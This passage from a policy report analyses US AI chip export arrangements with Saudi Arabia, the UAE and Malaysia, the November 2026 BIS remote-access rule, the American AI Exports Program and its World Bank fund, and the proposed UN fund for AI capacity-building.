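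The political risk to the Emirati concession is about to grow. The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* reported in November that Warren will chair the Senate Banking Committee from January 2027. She will be able to hold hearings three months before BIS has to decide what to do about G42, though she cannot rewrite the rule alone and the White House says it has full confidence in Lutnick.

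## Saudi Arabia and Malaysia: two other hosts dealing with the United States

Saudi Arabia and Malaysia also use American chips in their data centres, but they have dealt with the United States from very different positions. The Saudi government, like the Emirati one, needed American permission to get advanced chips, and it offered investment, a closer military partnership and promises about security. Companies in Malaysia could generally import the same chips without a licence until November 2026. The Malaysian government tightened its rules mainly when the United States threatened to require licences.

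### The Saudi agreement and Humain

Saudi Arabia is pursuing its AI plans through Humain, a company launched in May 2025. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. According to Chavez, Humain aims to process 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030, using 6.6 gigawatts of data centres. It began with two American partners. Amazon's cloud company agreed to invest more than $5 billion jointly with Humain in an "AI Zone", and Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 GB300 chips as the core of a planned 500-megawatt cluster.

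No agreement between the two governments covered either project until the crown prince visited Washington in November 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) announced an AI memorandum of understanding that would give the kingdom American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The White House had no details to give when a reporter asked for them (Kelley, in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement*). The Saudi foreign minister and the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, also signed a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership", which is apparently the same arrangement. Their joint statement, printed in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, covers chip supply, data centres, AI applications, investment and "building national capabilities", but has no terms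 on inspections, customer checks or model testing.

The AI memorandum was a small part of a large package. The two leaders also signed a defence agreement, and Trump approved arms sales that included future deliveries of F-35 fighters. Their governments declared that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation, and the crown prince raised his country's pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. An American official who wanted to punish a breach of the AI terms would have to consider the effect on the rest of the package.

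The chip approval that Humain shared with G42 came a day after the White House announcement. BIS "is engaging with the companies" on the security and reporting requirements attached to the approval, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. This suggests that the two sides were still working out the conditions when the department announced the approval. BIS promised to monitor compliance, but the statement did not explain how. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's policy paper *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* still raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clearer roadmap for Gulf exports.

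Just Security estimates that the approval covers enough chips for only one 100-megawatt data centre. Humain's planned site for Elon Musk's company xAI, which Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) puts at 500 megawatts, would take about five approvals of that size, and the full 6.6 gigawatts would take 66. The July 2026 upgrade that let G42 buy without a licence did not cover Saudi Arabia. In late 2026 BIS could therefore still attach conditions to each new Saudi order, and Humain still needed approval for most of the chips it wanted. The Saudi safeguards are weaker on paper than the Emirati ones, but Washington has kept more of its bargaining power with Saudi Arabia.

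### How the Saudi and Emirati deals differ

Chavez compared four Gulf projects in October 2025, shortly before the Saudi agreement. The differences lie mostly in who would run the machines.

| Project | Who runs the computing | Security framework announced by October 2025 | What the host controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Microsoft | A contract between the companies, with penalties | The buildings, through G42 |
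| Stargate UAE | American companies, for the main AI systems | A partnership between the governments, with details unsettled | The campus, through G42 |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Amazon runs the cloud, and Humain builds and runs Saudi models | None | Unclear, because the companies have not disclosed who owns the site |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | None | Probably everything |

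Microsoft and Amazon run the cloud themselves, so they would notice some kinds of misuse in the ordinary course of business. Nvidia, by contrast, sells hardware and software, and Humain would run the finished cluster. Chavez expected Saudi licences to carry the same conditions as Emirati ones, including American rights of inspection, but occasional inspections would reveal less than running the cluster every day.

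Two of the risks Chavez describes are greatest where the host has this much control. In the first, which Chavez calls drift, an operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then some cooling equipment, then another building. Each step looks minor and complies with the rules, so nobody reviews the whole site again, even though it is no longer the site American officials assessed. The second risk concerns the models trained on the chips. Saudi officials describe the Nvidia cluster as a sovereign asset for training national models, and they could set their own rules on data, transparency and military use, which might differ from American expectations even if every chip stays in the country.

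The Saudi deals were looser largely because US officials gave them less attention. Microsoft's contract with G42 came out of months of work by several US agencies and scrutiny in Congress, while the Humain deals seem to have had a lighter review. The November 2025 memorandum gave the Saudi projects an intergovernmental framework, but the published statements did not specify who inspects what.

BIS had a standard procedure for such cases, the Data Center Validated End-User programme of 2024, which let it approve a foreign operator in advance in return for audits and regular reports. No Gulf company appears to have joined by October 2025, perhaps because individual deals were easier to get. BIS abolished the programme in November 2026.

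### Malaysia's boom and the permit rule

Malaysia's data-centre industry grew because Singapore was short of space and power. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers turned to the nearby Malaysian state of Johor, where land and labour were cheap. By January 2025 Johor had 22 data centres operating, eight under construction and more than 30 planned, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Οι τεχνολογικοί κολοσσοί θα πληρώνουν περισσότερο για ενέργεια στη Μαλαισία* (2025).

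In Malaysia, 55 of 117 approved data centre projects were running by November 2026, and developers had secured electricity for a pipeline of 12.3 gigawatts (The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026)). The energy ministry expects data centres to account for 11% of the country's power demand in 2027 and 21% by 2050 (The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*).

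American officials worried that some of the chips going to Malaysia would end up in China, or that Chinese companies would use them in Malaysia. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on Chinese engineers who planned to build AI models in Malaysian data centres.

The Malaysian trade ministry first responded that this might well be legal. In a statement of 18 June, carried in Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance* (2025), it said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export-control law, but that it was checking whether anyone had broken other laws. Data centres could make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law, although the ministry advised companies to respect other countries' export controls to avoid sanctions.

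Less than four weeks later, on 14 July, the same ministry required a permit for all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of American origin. It did not need a new law because it used Section 12 of the Act, a catch-all clause for goods not on the official control list. Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025) adds that anyone who knows or suspects that the chips will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them.

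The United States had applied pressure in the meantime. The week before the announcement, Bloomberg reported that it planned to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia. Malaysian exporters also faced a 25% American tariff, and in the letter announcing it, the United States had warned about goods rerouted through third countries. A securities analyst cited in Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* interprets the permit rule as an attempt to stay clear of American export controls.

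The rule was narrow. Wong reported that it covered chips entering the country as well as those leaving, but the ministry mentioned only exports, transhipments and transits in the statement quoted in CNA's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips*. MIDF, a Malaysian investment bank, saw "zero impact" on data centres that kept their chips in the country (The Sun Malaysia's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*). A Chinese company could therefore keep renting computing time in Johor without breaking the new rule, although the June reports had been about that kind of use.

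Malaysia and the United States concluded a trade agreement about three months later, during Trump's tour of Asia in late October 2025, so the agreement cannot explain the permit rule. *Multiple Trade Deals Follow President Trump's Tour of Asia* (Hruby, Kashdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreement as strengthening trade and investment ties. Its practical force is uncertain. In August 2026, *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions*, a survey by the industry association CCIA, listed it among the concluded Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, but described what their digital provisions could do "if operationalized". In November 2026, when Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described the country's chip controls to The Star newspaper, he cited the Strategic Trade Act and the July permit rule. The agreement also did not protect Malaysia from the restrictions that Washington introduced that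 month.

### The American rule of November 2026

The restrictions Bloomberg had reported in July 2025 took 16 months to arrive, and a scandal seems to have sped them up. The United States had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, since 2024 over whether it had diverted chips to China. In November 2026 reports linked one of its former executives, an alleged Chinese spy, to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who briefly lost his job over the affair. Megaspeed says it takes American export law extremely seriously. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the scandal had greatly increased the government's willingness to act. BIS released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

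The first of the rule's two main parts applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any of about 20 other restricted countries, or to their subsidiaries abroad. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of chip power, which equals about 750 Nvidia H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI puts the DayOne campus in Johor at about 584,000 H100-equivalents, so a customer could reach the limit by renting about 0.13% of it. BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading one customer over several of them.

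Data-centre operators have several new duties, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out:

- They need to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and whether those customers train or provide models for companies from restricted countries.
- They need a licence before they begin to serve such companies above the limit, even if the chips are already installed.
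- If they were already doing so when the rule took effect, they have 90 days to get a licence, which means until about 17 February 2027.
- If they will not give a chip supplier information about their customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the supplier reports them to BIS.

The second part of the rule covers five countries that BIS considers at higher risk of diversion: Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips going there now need a licence whatever their use. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, destination, product and quantity. However, the law firm memo *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) points out that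 American operators are not exempt from the first part.

The first part partly solves the problem of losing leverage once chips are delivered. BIS treats a change of use inside an existing data centre as a new transfer that needs permission, so chips that arrived years ago can come back under its control. The rule also partly replaces the limits on Chinese remote access that Just Security's analysts had expected to lapse in the Emirates. The Emirates kept its favourable treatment in the November rule, but The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that companies approved in July must still comply with the new data-centre control.

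BIS may not have the authority for every part of the rule. It used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power but that Congress never passed. WilmerHale's lawyers therefore doubt that existing law covers the whole rule. The penalty for an operator that misses the February deadline is also vague. BIS threatens "future export restrictions", which would hurt a company planning to expand much more than one whose data halls are already full.

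### Assurances from host governments

An export rule could instead require the host government to guarantee how the chips will be used. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had sorted countries into three tiers, and in July 2025 MIDF's analysts thought Washington might replace it with licences based on agreements between governments. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule but did not make such agreements a general condition for large shipments.

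Host governments can indirectly improve their companies' chances of approval by enforcing their own laws. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case, considering how effective each country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. But BIS's criteria are too general for a minister in Kuala Lumpur to know how many inspections would be enough. A signed assurance would at least give both sides a list of duties to check.

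### What Malaysia has enforced

Malaysia's permit rule was 16 months old when the Megaspeed scandal showed how little officials knew about the chips in their country. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers so that customs officers could register the equipment and check whether it later left the country (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). A week earlier, his ministry also had no details from data center operators about their clients based in China (The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb*, 2026).

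An export permit requirement is hard to enforce without import records. If officials do not know that 1,000 chips arrived, they cannot notice that 200 have left the country. They have to rely on exporters to apply for permits, which smugglers will not do.

The government changed its handling of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, within days. The New York Times had reported that the company ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese group Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL. (YTL says reports that its data centres helped to transfer chips to Chinese customers are "completely untrue".) On 12 November Johari had no plans to investigate. He told reporters that if the company bought the chips for its own use in a data centre, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). The next day his ministry said it was working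 with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips.

Johari's first answer was probably right about the law, because the permit rule does not cover renting. The customs inquiry concerned only whether chips had left Malaysia. Johari had said on 12 November that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported and re-exported chips, but later that month, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he had not yet seen documents proving it (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*).

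On 24 November, after BIS had blacklisted Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other firms, the ministry announced a notice to all data-centre operators. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) describes the notice as advice not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. The ministry promised action against anyone who had broken the law, but its published measures that month were inquiries, advice and plans for legislation. It announced no seizures or prosecutions under the permit rule, and did not say how many staff enforce it.

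The Malaysian government expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. It would require data centres to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Johari told The Star that the disclosure duty will cover only chips under American export controls. Malaysian officials would therefore collect information mainly to serve American rules, and would not learn from it which models operators run or whether anyone has tested them.

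The quality of the disclosures will depend on inspections. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites the technology site Tom's Hardware, which argued that power data can reveal discrepancies but cannot show how many chips a building holds. Johari had not said whether operators must report serial numbers or whether officials would visit. Many operators also rent out only space, power and cooling, and may not know who uses the computers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thought it understandable that the ministry lacked customer data, because no rule had required operators to provide it and most had signed confidentiality agreements.

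Washington could fill some of these gaps at little cost by sharing its licence applications and the new monthly reports, which will contain much of what Johari asked for, including buyers, quantities and dates. This would help Malaysian customs more than another warning, although BIS might hesitate to give commercial secrets to a government it does not fully trust. For now, each government expects the other to have the information. On 12 November Johari said that American officials could "always check with the government" about re-exports, but less than three weeks later he told parliament that his officials lacked the importers' names.

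### Promises for access and promises under threat

The Malaysian case suggests that a threat can produce a rule quickly. The ministry required permits 26 days after calling the chips uncontrolled, and in November 2026 the government announced a disclosure law, a customs inquiry and a notice to operators in less than two weeks. Between those two episodes, officials did not build the import register that the first rule needed. The government took steps that would be visible in Washington and left the slower work of collecting records until the next threat.

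The Saudi promise led to even less public law. The governments did not announce a Saudi export-control law, inspectorate or data-centre regulator as part of the deal. Humain has to satisfy BIS, and has good reason to while it waits for more chips. This may work well for chip security at one company, but it gives Saudi officials no practice in regulating others. If BIS granted Humain the licence-free status that G42 has, much of Humain's incentive to comply would disappear.

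The two countries differ in other ways that could explain the results. Saudi Arabia can direct one state-owned company, while Malaysia has 117 approved projects, many of them with foreign owners and tenants. Malaysia also earns money from Chinese customers and has to consider Beijing's reaction. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, by the consultants Okun and Viterale, notes that China's commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that companies enforcing American restrictions on Huawei chips could violate the country's law against foreign sanctions. A data centre in Johor that turns away a Chinese client to obey BIS could face a similar accusation.

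The United States' exemption for American companies also weakens its threat against the Malaysian government. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can keep importing chips without a licence. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect little harm to the builders they follow, whose clients are mostly large American cloud companies. The harm falls mainly on other operators, especially those with Chinese customers. The February deadline therefore gives these operators a strong reason to check their customers but gives the Malaysian government much less reason to hire inspectors.

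## The American AI Exports Program and its World Bank fund

The United States negotiated with the Gulf states and Malaysia one at a time, but it also has a general programme for selling American AI abroad. President Trump founded the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), made it US policy to support the worldwide use of American AI and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries. The Commerce Department, which runs the programme, has since renamed it the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program.

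### How the packages work

Companies form consortia that each offer foreign buyers a complete set of AI products. The Commerce Department set the terms in a call for proposals published in the Federal Register (2026). A standing, or "pre-set", consortium must cover five layers: hardware (including chips and cloud services), data systems, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. An American company must lead it, and normally at least 51% of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States. Companies from "countries of concern", which include China, cannot join.

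If the Commerce Department approves a package, American officials can promote it to foreign governments and companies, give its export licence applications priority and refer buyers to federal lenders. The department does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale. Priority on licences became more useful on 16 November 2026, when BIS released the rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries.

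The department announced its first approvals on the same day. It had received 78 applications by July and chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The companies won government support but not export contracts. A second type of consortium could apply from 30 November. The International Trade Administration, which runs the programme for the Commerce Department, calls these "on-demand" consortia. They form for a specific foreign deal and need to supply only the layers the deal requires.

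By late November, the programme had produced a catalogue, but no sales had been announced. That month, the department agreed to let Qatar import "tens of billions of dollars" worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). It is unclear whether any of the 33 consortia is involved in the deal.

A foreign government does not have to promise anything for a package to enter the catalogue. Commerce reviews the sellers before approval, but its call for proposals provides for no inspections after a sale, although any conditions in an export licence still apply. The programme also gives Washington little new leverage if the buyers would have bought American products without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could become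 a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. They want officials to treat it as economic statecraft, which would mean choosing deals for their strategic value.

### What became of the New Delhi announcements

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, announced several additions to the programme at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. By late 2026, some were much further along than others.

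| Measure | Money or staff announced | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Champions Initiative | None | In the programme's rules since April, with no publicly known foreign champion |
| Tech Corps | Up to 5,000 volunteers over five years | Service due to start in autumn, after the first sales |
| ExportAI, at the US Export-Import Bank | No total | Launched on 21 May |
| Edge AI, at the State Department | $200 million | Announced the day before Kratsios's speech, with no published results |
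| Treasury fund at the World Bank | None | No published budget or rules |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | None | Under way at the US standards agency, NIST |

The National Champions Initiative lets a foreign company supply the main hardware or the AI models in a package. The Commerce Department allows this only in exceptional cases and only for sales in the company's home country, so a Korean chip designer could be the champion in a package for South Korea but not in one for Indonesia. The administration is also planning a separate list of more than 25 American "AI National Champions", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The list is meant to help American companies win customers abroad.

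The Tech Corps, officially the Tech Prosperity Corps, is a branch of the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer service. Its first cohort was to have 500 volunteers, according to *US Plans Peace Corps Revamp to Gain Edge in AI Over China* (Lowenkron and Eastland, 2026). It serves only countries that host the Peace Corps and take part in the Exports Program (Peace Corps, 2026), so it is unlikely to reach rich countries that host large-scale computing, such as the Emirates. The planned autumn start looks doubtful because it depended on sales under the Exports Program, and the Commerce Department approved the program's first packages only in mid-November.

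Peace Corps volunteers would help teachers to plan lessons with AI, help health offices to analyse data and improve training data for farm advisers. Some could also advise on where buying AI would do the most good, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports Standards Financing to New Global Strategies*. On its recruitment page, *American Technology to Power Prosperity*, the Peace Corps promises volunteers mentors from "partner companies". A ministry could therefore get purchasing advice from a volunteer whose mentor works for a supplier. Meicen Sun of the University of Illinois expects the volunteers to act as "on-the-ground promoters" of American technology (MIT FutureTech's *The Peace Corps is recruiting volunteers to sell AI to developing nations* (2026)).

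Most of the new financing comes from American agencies that already supported exports or development. The Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign buyers pay for American goods, had its ExportAI scheme in place by May (Pillsbury, *DOC American AI Exports Program*, 2026). The State Department's Edge AI funding is for smartphones with AI functions in the Indo-Pacific. Money for the World Bank fund would instead pass through an institution owned by many governments.

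### Who controls the World Bank fund

Very little about the fund is public. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes it in half a sentence, saying that the Treasury is launching it "to help countries overcome AI adoption barriers". The announcement does not state the fund's size, list its donors or give a procedure for approving projects.

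The U.S. Department of the Treasury's budget request for 2027, *International Programs FY 2027 Executive Summary*, does not name the fund. One account in the request could pay for it, since the Treasury may use that account to contribute to trust funds at the World Bank and similar institutions. The Treasury requested $32.3 million for the account, down from the $75 million it received for 2026, and the money also has to cover any other urgent needs that arise during the year.

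Estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues imply that a typical 100-megawatt American data centre is worth about $10 billion, so even the full $32.3 million would cover only about 0.3% of one. The Treasury could stretch the money by subsidising loans, which the account allows. But without other donors or a much larger budget, the fund would be better suited to advice, software and small pilot projects than to data centres.

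American officials have given two descriptions of what the fund may buy. The White House announcement mentions only barriers to adopting AI, which could include poor training or a missing law. In his speech, Kratsios listed the fund among the institutions that would help developing countries "as they import the American AI stack". If he meant this literally, countries could spend the money only on American products.

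A formal buy-American rule would fit badly with what the Treasury asks of the World Bank elsewhere. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for more competition in projects that the Bank finances (the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement*). He also asked the Bank to give quality more weight and to examine bids from state-owned companies more closely. Both of these changes would probably help American suppliers compete with cheaper Chinese ones, so the fund could favour American products without a formal rule. Bessent discussed his priorities for the Bank at length in the statement but did not mention AI.

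It is also unclear who would choose the projects. The Bank sometimes has little say over a fund it holds. In the Gaza reconstruction fund, for example, it is a "limited trustee" that manages donors' contributions and pays them out under the direction of a separate Board of Peace (Gulf News' *World Bank to manage Gaza reconstruction fund*). Under a similar arrangement for AI, the Treasury or a board of its choosing would pick the projects, while the Bank managed and paid out the money. The Treasury could instead set the fund's general purpose and let Bank staff choose the projects.

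The World Bank fund appears to be earmarked funding, because the United States is the only known sponsor and chose the purpose. To become a pooled fund, like the one proposed at the United Nations, it would need other donors, and the United States would have to agree to give up control.

The World Bank has staff in poor countries and long-standing ties to their finance ministries, and an American programme can use both. It is also one of the few international bodies that the administration still favours. Since 2025 the United States has left more than 60 international organisations but has been "comparatively more supportive" of the Bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*.

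The administration expects a commercial return from such bodies. The Treasury proposed cancelling $197 million for the African Development Fund, which supports the continent's poorest countries. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *International Programs Congressional Budget Justification FY 2027* gives as one reason that the fund had not taken steps to attract American companies. The Treasury will presumably judge an AI fund partly by how much American technology it helps sell.

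The Bank's own plans for AI are less tied to one country's products. In October 2026 it announced an initiative to give governments shared, pay-as-you-go access to AI chips, at first mainly in Africa and Latin America, as an alternative to building national data centres (WAM's *World Bank Group launches first Digital Strategy to expand access, create Jobs* (2026)). The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises developing countries to avoid "deepening dependence on any single supplier". The World Bank's *Data and AI* also includes regulation and governance frameworks in the Bank's strategy. Bank staff might therefore spend some of the American money on regulators if they had real discretion over it, but the Bank could not make that choice as a limited trustee.

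### How much of the help is for governance

No published budget separates the money for governance from the money for sales, so any estimate of how it is split is rough. The only amount given for the New Delhi measures is the $200 million for smartphones. None of the announced money is specifically for an AI regulator.

Consortia must include cybersecurity in their packages, and the Commerce Department considers how well that cybersecurity matches American standards. This protects the buyer's systems from intruders and may help with chip security. But the department does not require consortia to test models for dangerous abilities or to report incidents to the buyer's government. Training, capacity-building and letters from interested buyers are optional in an application.

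The Tech Corps would teach some useful skills, since an official who has worked with an AI system is probably better able to regulate it. But the example assignments involve using AI and do not include drafting rules or examining models. Fox News' *Trump's science tech man lays out White House's global AI strategy* says this support is meant to help governments "learn how and where to use these tools".

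The AI Agent Standards Initiative comes closest to addressing model safety. It covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and includes research on their security and on how to establish their identity. Foreign regulators could adopt the resulting standards at little cost. But industry will lead the drafting, and one of the initiative's aims is American leadership in international standards.

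Almost all of the programme therefore builds demand for American products. Its supporters are open about this. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* lists American jobs, economic growth and less Chinese influence among the benefits, and calls for American AI to become "the global default".

### Sovereignty and the case against global governance

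In New Delhi, Kratsios defended the programme as a way for countries to gain independence. He defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He argued that developing countries are falling behind because they adopt AI too slowly, and that trying to build everything themselves would delay them further. He said they should buy the best available components now, keep sensitive data within their borders and let their own companies develop alternatives. The National Champions Initiative is meant to let them use American technology while building a domestic industry.

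Kratsios's objection to global governance follows from this emphasis on speed. By this reasoning, an international body that must approve or supervise AI could hold back the countries that need it most. He said AI cannot lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He preferred to adapt existing national rules sector by sector, so that a health ministry would deal with medical AI and a financial regulator with AI in banking.

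Parts of this argument are strong. A clinic without an AI system gets no benefit from a global rule on clinical AI, and a worldwide regulator might well serve its most powerful members. Sector regulators also know their own fields. But the health, banking and transport authorities would each have to understand AI, so this approach needs more trained regulators, and the programme does not pay for any.

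Buying technology also gives a country less control than Kratsios's definition suggests. A package can include cloud services, which the buyer rents. Even a government that owns its chips may need new American licences to replace them or add more. BIS showed in November 2026 that it can change the terms for an entire country in three days. The executive order aims to reduce dependence on adversaries, which does not rule out more dependence on the United States.

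The administration's opposition to international rules is selective. In the same order, Trump wanted American governance models adopted worldwide. Kratsios told the summit that the United States did not want to impose global standards. A country can also refuse an American product more easily than a binding treaty obligation. But if most countries bought the same packages, American companies and standards bodies would decide many questions that might otherwise go to a global institution.

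### Can a seller strengthen the buyer's regulator?

A regulator that can test a model can also reject it, delay its sale or demand expensive changes, so an American agency that measures its success by exports has little reason to fund such a regulator. The exporting company benefits from the sale immediately, while the harm from weak oversight may come years later and fall on people in the buying country.

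*America's AI Exports Program*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a commercial reason to help. It argues that governments may hesitate to buy American AI if they cannot get an impartial assessment of its performance and compliance with local law. It proposes giving priority to packages that include "sovereign evaluations toolkits", hardware and software that a country could use to test models itself. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would help. Sellers confident in their products should welcome this, because buyers will pay more for quality they can check.

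The United States already strengthens some foreign authorities while pursuing its own commercial interests. The Treasury's Office of Technical Assistance trains finance ministries and central banks, and the department requested $35 million for it in 2027. Its stated benefits include more trade and investment opportunities for American businesses. A similar office for AI regulators could presumably win political support on the same grounds, but the Exports Program does not include one.

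The toolkits would help most with faults that buyers notice and care about, such as poor performance in a local language. A buyer has less reason to pay for tests of harms that fall mainly on other countries, such as a model's usefulness to hackers. The think tank also wants the tests to help sell American models by building trust in them "over competitor models". A regulator would need to be free to run the tests on Chinese models as well, publish the results and refuse an American product that failed. The Commerce Department's April call for proposals did not require such toolkits.

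## The proposed United Nations fund for AI capacity

The United Nations wants to set up a fund for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. It would be a pooled fund, meaning that governments, foundations and companies would pay into one account and a committee would spend the money under the same rules for every recipient. The American fund at the World Bank, by contrast, appears to be earmarked. Unlike the US Treasury, the UN has published a fairly detailed design for its fund. But by late November 2026, the UN fund had no publicly known donors.

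### From an advisory body to Bridgetown

The idea comes from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group that advised António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. In September 2024 the group concluded that no existing fund had the scale and mandate "to put a floor under the AI divide", and it recommended a new one. The same month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that did not create a fund. *Objective 5.9*, a UN web page that tracks the Compact's promises, records that members asked Guterres to suggest "innovative voluntary financing options".

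Guterres responded in July 2025 with a report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966).

| Date | Step | What it settled about money |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The advisory body recommends a global fund | Existing funds are too small or have the wrong mandate |
| September 2024 | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact | Any contributions will be voluntary |
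| July 2025 | Guterres submits A/79/966 | An initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion |
| February 2026 | Guterres speaks at the AI summit in New Delhi | A target of $3 billion |
| 23 November 2026 | The UN and Barbados hold a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown | About $3 billion in initial pledges sought, with no donors named |

The target has risen to the top of the original range, but support has not visibly increased. In their closing declaration at Bridgetown, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the hosts urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the declaration as a political appeal without firm financial commitments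 and found no evidence of support from Washington or Beijing.

The fund also has weaker backing inside the UN than two related bodies. In New Delhi, Guterres credited the General Assembly with creating a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but said only that it had "encouraged" him to call for the fund (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). UN accounts of the Bridgetown summit still describe the fund as his proposal and mention no further recommendations on its rules or budget, so A/79/966 remains the best guide to its design. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to find the donors.

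### How the fund would work

In A/79/966, Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" and matches each with the kind of money it could realistically attract.

| Tier | Typical computing | Typical state of government policy | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Very little, with unreliable power and internet | Usually no AI strategy, or one without a plan | Aid, philanthropy, the state budget |
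| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic machines in universities or ministries | Often a strategy, with patchy rules | Mostly the same as tier 0 |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or mid-sized clusters | A strategy that ministries are carrying out | Development banks and mixed public-private finance |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | National platforms and advanced cloud services | Working systems of data governance | More private capital |
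| 4, "AI developers" | Enough to train large models | Rules that officials adapt as the technology changes | Mostly private investors and lenders |

The fund would begin with tier 0 countries, and with tier 1 countries where appropriate. It aims to give each country a "minimum irreducible" capacity, which means some computing power, data, trained people and usable models, together with a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. Guterres expects this minimum to be similar in size across countries at first. Over two to four years, the initial money would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 and help some of them towards tier 2. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

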